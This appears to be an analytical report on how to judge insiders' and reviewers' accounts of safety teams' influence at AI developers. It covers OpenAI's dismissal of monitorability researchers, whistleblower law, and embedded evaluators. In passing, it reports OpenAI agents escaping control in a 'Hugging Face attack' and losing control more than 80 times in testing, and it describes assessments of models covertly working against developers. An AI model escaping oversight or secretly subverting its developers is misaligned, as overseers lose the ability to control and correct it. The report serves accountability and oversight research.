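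The same person may also sign several documents, so adding up signatures can overstate the number of insiders involved. Fortune named nine former OpenAI employees who wrote to California's attorney general in 2025 about the company's plan to end non-profit control. Five of them, including Daniel Kokotajlo, had also joined a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Kokotajlo had signed the 2024 letter too.

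Leaked messages, such as the e-mailed warnings about monitoring at OpenAI, are valuable because people usually wrote them before they knew how a decision would turn out. But whoever leaks messages chooses which ones to reveal.

Witnesses under oath risk prosecution if they lie, and the other side's lawyers can question them. But they answer only what the lawyers ask, and the lawyers are trying to win a case, so a question important to someone studying safety teams, such as who saw a test report first, may never come up.

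### Five tests for an insider's account

An insider's claim is stronger evidence if they saw what they describe. When Fortune asked Kokotajlo in 2024 about safety researchers leaving OpenAI, he knew his own reasons but could only suspect that others shared them. He also said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over which research on AI risks the company considered fit to publish. Researchers deal with publication rules themselves, so this claim deserves more weight than his guess about his colleagues' motives.

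Records made at the time also help. Unlike a later recollection, a dated message shows who received a warning and how strong it was before anyone knew the outcome.

Readers should then consider what the insider risked by speaking, because someone who takes a risk to speak is more likely to be sincere, though they can still be mistaken. In October 2025 Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised how the company had treated Nathan Calvin's advocacy group, and noted that doing so might put his career at risk. Fortune (2025) covered the dispute. Achiam's case is mildly favourable to OpenAI, since he stayed and received a new title a few months later.

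Independent confirmation is stronger evidence than repeated reports of one person's account, especially when it comes from someone who would have preferred to deny it. In a letter to Sam Altman, the US lawmakers Warren and Trahan cited Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India, which Microsoft first denied and later admitted. That admission supports Kokotajlo's account far more than additional articles quoting him would.

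A company's reply to an insider's claims is more useful if it is specific enough to check. If the company says its safety board approved the model on 3 May, somebody may be able to show that this is false, but nobody can check a statement that it takes safety seriously. Silence is weak evidence of guilt, because lawyers often advise companies to say nothing about former staff.

### What departing staff have said

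When Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team in May 2024, he wrote that safety culture and processes had taken second place to attractive products, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI продовжує трясти*. He had asked for resources himself, so he knew directly how the company treated his team. Other people also say the team's requests for chips were refused, which supports part of his account, but his judgement of the whole company's culture is harder to confirm.

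Three months later John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had helped lead the training of its models, gave almost the opposite account. He wrote that a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for leaving, and that the company's leaders were keen to invest in it. Both men went to Anthropic, so a wish to please their new employer can't easily explain their disagreement.

Leike's and Schulman's positions may better explain why their statements differ. OpenAI had put Schulman in charge of its alignment work after it closed Leike's team, and he may have found executives more willing to listen, or have wanted to leave on good terms. The two statements are also compatible, since a company can pay for plenty of alignment research and still overrule safety staff when a launch is near.

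Miles Brundage left OpenAI that October partly because of its limits on what he could publish. Fortune reported that he also left because people often dismiss warnings from inside the industry as hype. Employees may therefore have to leave a company, and lose their access to its decisions, before outsiders believe their warnings about those decisions.

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that the organisation faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. This is a first-hand account from a company that has had fewer leaks than OpenAI, but he did not name any decision that the pressure had changed.

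Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 got much more attention, because he warned that some AI researchers believed their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that Coxon later pledged to donate his equity, which makes a financial motive less likely. But his warning was about how dangerous the technology is. A researcher who thought nobody knew how to make such systems safe could hold the same view even at a company where safety staff won every argument.

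### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked on monitorability, or how well people can follow a model's reasoning by reading the "chain of thought" it writes before answering. Jasmine Wang co-led work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Korbak had also been the main technical contact for METR, the non-profit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

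A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep its September promise to embed outside safety evaluators, not to go ahead with developments that make models harder to monitor, and to reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, with clear rules for working with outside safety organisations.

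The most detailed account of the events is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak and suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. Security staff asked to see the researchers' chats with him on their personal phones, and found that some researchers had turned on disappearing messages in the Signal app. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak.

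The three safety researchers OpenAI fired say the company gave them different reasons: Korbak's was how he had communicated with METR, Balesni's was that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and Wang's was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's e-mail. Wang replied that the company had given her access for recruiting and had failed to remove it when she asked, and that she reported herself within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. In a post printed in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said he believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents.

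OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express printed in full. The company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It added that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific examples (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, 2026).

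| Question | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI investigate how they handled information? | Yes | Yes |
| Did staff use Signal to talk to Greenblatt? | Yes | Yes, and it had not approved the app |
| Was this a reason for the dismissals? | Korbak and Balesni say leaders cited disappearing messages | It wasn't the only reason |
| Did they mishandle sensitive information? | No | Yes, more than once |
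| Did their safety concerns lead to the dismissals? | They believe so | No |
| Should OpenAI keep its models monitorable and work with outside assessors? | Yes | Yes |

The two sides agree about the investigation, the use of Signal and the broad aims of the letter, but disagree about whether the researchers broke rules and why OpenAI dismissed them. The researchers know what they did and what managers told them, but can only infer the executives' reasons. OpenAI's leaders know those reasons, but have an obvious interest in what the public believes about them.

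Few public records could settle the matter. Korbak says OpenAI gave him nothing in writing. The disappearing messages may have erased evidence that would have cleared the researchers or counted against them. The three researchers' accounts also support one another less than they seem to, because the researchers wrote the letter together.

OpenAI's reply states its conclusion firmly but describes what the researchers did only vaguely. Its spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the e-mail itself, which makes it harder to understand the reason Wang says she was given. OpenAI may have found something else, or managers may have explained the decision badly. Balesni wrote on X that part of him wished it had been a badly run investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep, as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal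 chats*.

The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other people who did the same things. Its investigators interviewed more than these three employees. The researchers' explanation would look much stronger if a product engineer had also used disappearing messages with an outsider and kept their job, while OpenAI's would look much stronger if it had dismissed everyone who did so.

OpenAI had dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The dismissal is consistent with a pattern of using leak rules against critics, but also with the simpler explanation that safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most employees do and so run into confidentiality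 rules more often.

### What the case shows about influence

Even if OpenAI dismissed the three because of their safety work, this wouldn't show that they lacked influence, since a company has little reason to dismiss critics whom everyone ignores. Their letter suggests they had some standing. They wrote that staff could disagree openly and that OpenAI encouraged them to draw on outside experts. Balesni discussed his work on monitorability with board members and top executives, and understood that senior people supported it.

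The researchers had a reason to stress this support, because it helps answer the charge that they acted without permission. But their account of it also weakens any claim that OpenAI had always ignored its safety staff, which makes the account more believable. Korbak had praised the company's openness before he lost his job. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes him as writing that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so.

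Insiders can have access to executives without having influence, so what happens to their requests matters too. In the Journal's account, Korbak argued inside OpenAI that METR wouldn't get enough access for its investigation. Mia Glaese, who runs research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that worked with METR. He got less than he wanted, but outsiders can't tell whether METR would have had even less access without him.

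The outcome on monitorability is less clear. Over the summer Balesni posted Greenblatt's proposal against harder-to-monitor models in an internal channel that included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Pachocki has publicly expressed the same worry. No public record shows that OpenAI changed a model's design as a result, which would be the best evidence that the researchers influenced what it trained.

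Two later developments match their recommendations. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Later that month Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits to their models' capabilities until people can better understand and monitor them, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*.

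The letter probably didn't cause the agreements, though it may have made it more embarrassing to drop METR. On 12 September, before the dismissals, Altman had already promised to embed evaluators, and OpenAI also linked the agreements to the accord it had signed at the White House. A simple preference attainment score would still count both agreements as successes for the letter.

There has been less visible progress on the third recommendation. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, and people who write to a dismissed friend are likely to be unusually sympathetic to him. Zvi observed that current staff hadn't commented on the dismissals, possibly out of fear, loyalty or because of ordinary company rules. The agreements with the four assessors don't fully address this concern. According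 to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one of them, Apollo Research, has to involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance.

Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October to ask what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and requested answers by 13 November. Specific answers would be much better evidence than either side's public statements.

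### Testimony and allegations in court

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued the company over its move away from non-profit control. In October 2025 his lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever under oath as a witness who was not a party to the case. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo that criticised Altman and was meant for the directors who later removed him in November 2023.

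The material that Sutskever gave the board included an example about a safety review. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, describes it in *The Optimist* (2025), her book about Altman. In her account, Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the GPT-4 Turbo model didn't need to go through the joint safety board. When Murati checked, the company's top lawyer denied saying this.

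If that is right, an executive nearly let a model skip a review that the safety board was there to carry out. The evidence included screenshots of messages from the time. But Sutskever testified that most or all of his screenshots came from Murati, and that he hadn't checked some of the memo's other claims with the people involved. His knowledge was second-hand even though he testified under oath, so on this point a sworn account from Murati or the lawyer would be stronger evidence than his.

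A complaint that opens a lawsuit is weaker evidence than testimony, because it contains one side's untested allegations. In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, sued the company and its owner, SpaceX. His law firm, Sanford Heisler, published the filing as *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026). Kim says he repeatedly told supervisors that xAI was neglecting safety in its Grok chatbot. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports his claim that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety problems to its leaders.

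The American Bazaar adds that Kim mainly blames Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder who has since left, rather than Musk. If Kim is right, one executive kept safety concerns from reaching the people above him, which a right of appeal is meant to prevent. xAI has published very little about who decides on launches, so even a disputed account is useful. The court could compare Kim's account with his complaints to supervisors, the invitation to the presentation and any earlier reviews of his work. His case would be weaker if managers had criticised his performance months before he raised concerns.

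California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames an internal culture that put growth and speed above safety. The state makes its allegations "on information and belief", meaning that it has reason to believe them but no first-hand knowledge. It also accuses OpenAI of refusing to hand over detailed information about similar incidents.

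OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state had singled out the company for a problem every major AI developer has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The reply addresses the charge that OpenAI is unusual but not the charge about its culture. If the case continues, the state may be able to question safety staff and executives under oath about the same decisions.

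### What distorts insiders' accounts

Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that banned them from ever criticising the company and from disclosing that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox that month. Altman said he was embarrassed, hadn't known about the threat to equity, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company removed the terms from its exit documents and released former staff from them, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

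These agreements make the earlier record hard to interpret. If ten safety researchers left in 2022 without complaining, they may have been satisfied or may have signed one of these agreements. Kokotajlo refused to sign and said he expected to lose equity worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Few people could afford this, so before the change critics were more likely to come from the small group willing to accept such a loss.

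After OpenAI retreated from the terms, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. Whistleblower Network News reported that five senators then asked Altman about agreements that might have stopped staff from reporting risks to regulators. Former employees who can lawfully criticise a company may still owe it confidentiality, which could be why so many public statements contain strong opinions and few details.

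Equity can affect honest people even without a threat, because anyone with shares in an AI developer loses money if their criticism lowers its value. Kim has a different financial interest. He is suing xAI for damages and says he forfeited equity when it dismissed him, according to *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a blog post by the law firm BAM Law. He therefore has a financial reason to blame xAI, though he would have the same reason if everything he says is true.

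A new job can bias people too. Someone who joins a rival has a reason to describe their old employer as careless, while someone who hopes to return, or to work with former colleagues, has a reason to be polite. Safety researchers often feel loyal to the company's stated mission as well as to its managers, so loyalty can lead them to criticize the company or to defend it. In one letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni accused OpenAI of spreading fear but also called it special and said they were proud to have worked there.

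Criticism from current staff deserves extra weight because they have the most recent knowledge and the most to lose. So does praise from people who have left for good. Praise from current employees and angry criticism from dismissed ones need more support from documents.

### Legal protection for whistleblowers

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer of the most capable models may not use a contract to stop these employees from reporting certain dangers, or punish them for doing so. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

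The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's own rules, for example by not following its published safety framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by not following its safety framework when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). The law would protect an employee who took reasonable evidence of the same breach to the attorney general.

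The law might protect an employee who tells a manager that a new design could let a dangerous model escape control. It wouldn't protect the employee for telling METR, a journalist or a friend at another company, because none of them is on the list of protected recipients. Korbak and Balesni could therefore have protection for the concerns they raised inside OpenAI but not for their conversations with Greenblatt.

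If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps employees when motives were mixed, because they don't have to prove that the report was the only reason. The rule was not yet in force when Kim lost his job in September 2025, so his case depends on California's older, more general whistleblower law. Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower protections have applied to reports about breaches of the AI Act.

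SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, to give anyone who makes a report monthly updates, and to inform officers and directors of the reports at least once a quarter. This gives safety staff a route to the board that doesn't depend on their manager's permission. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised and aggregated yearly summary of the whistleblower reports his office receives. Outsiders will get a regular count for the first time, though a rise could mean that companies are ignoring more warnings or that employees are less afraid to report them.

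## Reviewers and investigators with inside access

Whistleblowers choose what to reveal and can rarely support it with a full set of documents. Reviewers whom a company lets in, and investigators who can demand its records, can ask their own questions and check the answers against emails, budgets and meeting notes. They have directly examined how much say safety specialists had in spaceflight and aviation, but at AI developers they have mostly examined the models.

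### The inquiry into NASA's safety organisation

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during the launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, led by retired admiral Harold Gehman, investigated the causes for almost seven months. It had more than 120 staff and help from about 400 NASA engineers, reviewed over 30,000 documents and held more than 200 formal interviews. It promised witnesses confidentiality so that they could speak freely.

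After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission recommended that NASA create an independent safety office with direct authority over safety across the agency. NASA set up an office at its headquarters, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that by 2003 this office made policy and gave advice but didn't run the safety work on the shuttle. The people who did that work got most of their funding from the shuttle programme, so they depended on the managers they were supposed to check.

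The Board could also trace how a single decision was made. During the flight, engineers asked three separate times for pictures of the wing, but managers never obtained any. Safety representatives attended the relevant meetings but stayed passive, so engineers couldn't pass doubts upwards through them. The engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA normally required proof that it was safe.

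Safety staff who say nothing in a meeting may simply agree with the plan, but the budget records made a more troubling explanation for their silence more likely. The Board recommended giving the headquarters office its own funding and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

People investigating a disaster can easily mistake ordinary behaviour for a cause, since safety staff may have been just as quiet before flights that went well. The Board partly addressed this problem by tracing how NASA had handled earlier foam strikes and by comparing the agency with the US Navy's submarine and reactor programmes.

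### The expert panel on Boeing

In 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, Congress ordered a review of safety management at aircraft manufacturers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) appointed 24 experts, who published their report on Boeing in February 2024. They had read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, drawn on seven surveys and interviewed over 250 people.

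The FAA lets some Boeing employees certify parts of the company's aircraft on its behalf. Like safety testers at an AI developer, they can delay their own employer's products. Boeing had changed who managed these employees, and the panel found that this gave other managers fewer chances to interfere. But retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first. Someone who looked only at the new reporting lines would have missed that risk.

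The panel also found that senior managers and other employees viewed the company's safety culture quite differently, and that pilots had too little input into aircraft design. Because the panel wasn't investigating particular accidents, its evidence can show that pilots lacked a dependable way to influence designs, but not that their advice would have changed any one aircraft.

### The pledges of September 2026

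AI companies used to keep tight control over what outside testers published. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reported testers' findings in its own launch documents "where possible and relevant", which let the company choose what to include. As late as June 2026, METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish a post about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model.

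Anthropic had already tried a more open arrangement. For a 2025 review of one of the company's risk reports, METR received internal documents and written answers to questions, and interviewed key employees.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work temporarily inside a company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic and OpenAI have published terms for embedded evaluators, but the other signatories are not known to have anything comparable.

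Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes an ambitious role for embedded evaluators, who would follow the decisions that govern how models are built and deployed, speak directly to employees and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. This is close to what someone studying a safety team's influence would want. But Accenture's own assignment is only to test models and their safeguards. Accenture is also an awkward choice for checking on Anthropic's managers, because each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

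### METR at Anthropic

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

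The exception for legal privilege could matter more than it seems to. If safety staff warn that a launch would break a published framework, the argument may continue in confidential legal advice, and METR may be unable to see how the company resolved it.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can object publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information. Anthropic gives other reviewers less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing a chapter of a risk report, needs approval to publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

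Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as a way for the company to be accountable for its decisions without publishing everything behind them. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement, which gives METR some reason to avoid a serious quarrel.

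A separate METR study shows what such access can achieve and how redaction can limit it. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work, though companies let it use their models for free.

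METR could read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic claimed that AI had greatly sped up its research but had less than doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

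METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders could not have made this comparison from the public text. But it doesn't show who chose Anthropic's firmer wording or whether any of the company's safety staff objected. Executives may have pushed for it, or a safety researcher may have been trying to shorten a complicated passage.

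The public can't fully check METR's work either. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the missing details could help other developers speed up too. When a British House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland office, declined to supply the full report and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify.

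McCandlish's reason is sensible for hiding how a company trains its models, but it would be much weaker for hiding how managers treat advice. Competitors would learn very little about building AI from reading that Anthropic's executives had rejected, say, three of 20 safety recommendations, so findings about influence might be redacted less heavily than findings about technology.

### OpenAI's four agreements

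On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four research organisations. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will check how good OpenAI's alignment tests are and what they leave out. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help monitor and correct training.

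The table compares these agreements with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| Reviewer | Duration | Documents and data | Staff interviews | Internal messages | Redaction | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Began in October 2026 | Similar to internal risk assessors, with three exceptions | Staff may talk as they would to a colleague | Internal tools similar to risk assessors' | Narrow categories agreed in advance; METR may object publicly | Yes, with no company veto |
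| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Approved staff; OpenAI involved before substantive talks with others | No access to Slack | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Two reports, with limits on what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | First phase covers one training run | Samples from the run and its monitoring records | As agreed with OpenAI | No access to Slack | Confidential information | Yes, after redaction |
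| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, alignment tests and safety documents | Researchers who can provide context | No access to Slack | Confidential information | Yes, except results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Continues as a collaboration | Model internals and training runs | Its researchers work at OpenAI | No access to Slack | Confidential information | Yes, but mainly writes for OpenAI's researchers |

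Altman had promised "employee-like access", and critics argue that these terms fall far short of it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be properly allowed to talk to employees, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio. She thought interviews essential because employees tell reviewers what they have missed. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI can often approve the individual researchers as well as choose whom they speak to. (Its publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

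OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that even METR's scope was "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed, which would have included internal incidents. Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote that shortly before he left he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. According to thezvi, he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's pledge, and nobody had a good answer.

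OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and request official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, wrote that the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

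OpenAI is giving outsiders more than it did in June, when its own staff had to approve METR's post, and a reviewer who wants to test a model may learn more from training records than from reading Slack. But the agreements don't fulfil the September pledge, because they don't let reviewers read staff messages or talk to whoever they like, as an ordinary employee can. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so the fairest test of its intentions will be whether the next agreements allow both.

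The missing access matters more for studying influence than for studying models. Suppose a researcher tells Apollo over lunch that a manager ignored her warning about a launch. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule prevents reviewers from publishing gossip. But safety teams exert much of their influence in conversations that leave no document, and without Slack, Apollo will have fewer ways to confirm them.

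### Whether anyone is examining how companies treat safety advice

All four organisations are studying models, training or safeguards. In this first phase, OpenAI hasn't asked any of them to find out what happens when its safety staff give advice. Zvi makes the broader complaint that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

Transluce's planned second assessment comes closest to examining the influence of internal safety teams. OpenAI and Transluce intend it to include information on how test results inform release decisions. If that information includes the dates on which executives saw each result and the launch plans from before and after, Transluce could show whether the results affected those decisions. A general description of the release process would add little to the framework OpenAI has already published. The two organisations could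 also change or drop the second assessment, which is still only an intention.

METR has more freedom at Anthropic. It can publish on the company's "practices", a term broad enough to cover how executives respond to safety staff, and its people can talk to both groups. But Anthropic hasn't specifically asked for such a study, and METR's expertise is mostly in testing models. METR might well decide that its six people can do more good by looking for dangerous behaviour.

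A study of models can still produce indirect evidence about influence. If Transluce finds a serious gap in OpenAI's alignment tests, it could ask whether anyone had proposed a test to fill it. If managers had refused such a proposal, that would suggest that safety staff lacked influence, but if nobody had noticed the gap, reviewers would learn nothing about how managers treat advice. Reviewers would only need to ask one more question and get permission to publish the answer.

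### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

The investigation into the July attack on Hugging Face shows how easily a study of models can leave out the organisation around them. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the attack. They first had two days at OpenAI's offices, and two later invitations brought the total to six days. They had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

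They studied what OpenAI's agents had done and how the agents had reasoned and worked together. They weren't trying to establish who at OpenAI had decided how closely to monitor tests, or what had happened to the two employees' e-mailed warnings. Six days would hardly have been enough for that anyway. The Columbia investigators had more than 30 times as long and could examine NASA's budgets and meetings.

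METR and Redwood also sent one researcher each to a separate pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and lent them devices that couldn't leave the building, according to CNA. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The reviewers had no right to disclose those redactions on their own, though they expected more openness in future. If the longer report had criticised how managers handled safety advice, the public might not have known.

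### California's complaint against OpenAI

Government investigators can demand more access than a company offers. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California served the company with an investigative subpoena, a legal order to hand over information, in October and sued it in November.

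The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it had not properly secured, broke its own internal policies, and kept going despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. No court had ruled on these allegations when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* described the case.

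The state's wording could describe either ignoring a sign or missing it, and the difference matters greatly for a study of safety teams. If a safety researcher reported the escape and a manager carried on regardless, the researcher lacked influence over that decision. If nobody noticed the escape, managers had no advice to reject, although earlier decisions about staff and monitoring might explain why nobody was looking.

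The alleged breach of internal policies could also have more than one explanation. A manager may have deliberately bypassed a rule that the safety team wrote, or an engineer may not have known that the rule applied. To tell which happened, investigators would need the policy, any request for an exception, and the reply.

The state apparently had few such records when it sued. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI had answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Messages to outsiders would seldom show who had won an internal argument. If this description is accurate, the state's claims about OpenAI's culture probably rest more on public information and what insiders have told it or the press than on the company's internal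 correspondence.

OpenAI denies being uncooperative. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. He listed technical reports, independent reports and stronger safeguards among its responses to the attack. OpenAI also told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That admission is stronger evidence than the state's allegations about culture, but it doesn't show how many of the incidents safety staff had warned about.

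The lawsuit may become much more informative if it reaches discovery, when each side must give the other relevant documents. A court could then make OpenAI produce internal messages that no embedded reviewer has been promised. However, the state will look for evidence that OpenAI endangered the public, and would have little reason to publicise the times executives listened to their safety staff. The case could also settle with most of the documents still secret.

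### Audits required by law

Embedded reviewers depend on a company's continued goodwill, and lawsuits usually come after something has gone wrong. Regular audits required by law avoid both problems. California's Senate Bill 53 doesn't require outside audits, but Illinois has passed an audit law for AI developers.

How much such audits reveal about influence depends on the standard auditors use. If they check only whether OpenAI followed its published safety framework, they could give the company full marks even if the chief executive had rejected every recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, because the framework lets him do so. Like the ratings of published policies, such an audit would reward a company for writing rules that are easy to follow. To show outsiders how much influence the group has, auditors would have to count the rejected recommendations separately and have permission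 to publish the number.

It also matters who chooses and pays the auditor. A firm that wants its contract renewed has a reason to understate any conflict it finds. Government-appointed inspectors would have less reason to please the company, though the government might find it harder to recruit people who understand the models.

### Records worth asking for

Reviewers with limited time would learn most from records that show what the company intended to do before its safety staff intervened.

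| Record | What it could show | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Dated safety recommendations, including drafts and withdrawn ones | What the team wanted, and whether it softened its advice before sending it | A withdrawn request may mean the team found an error |
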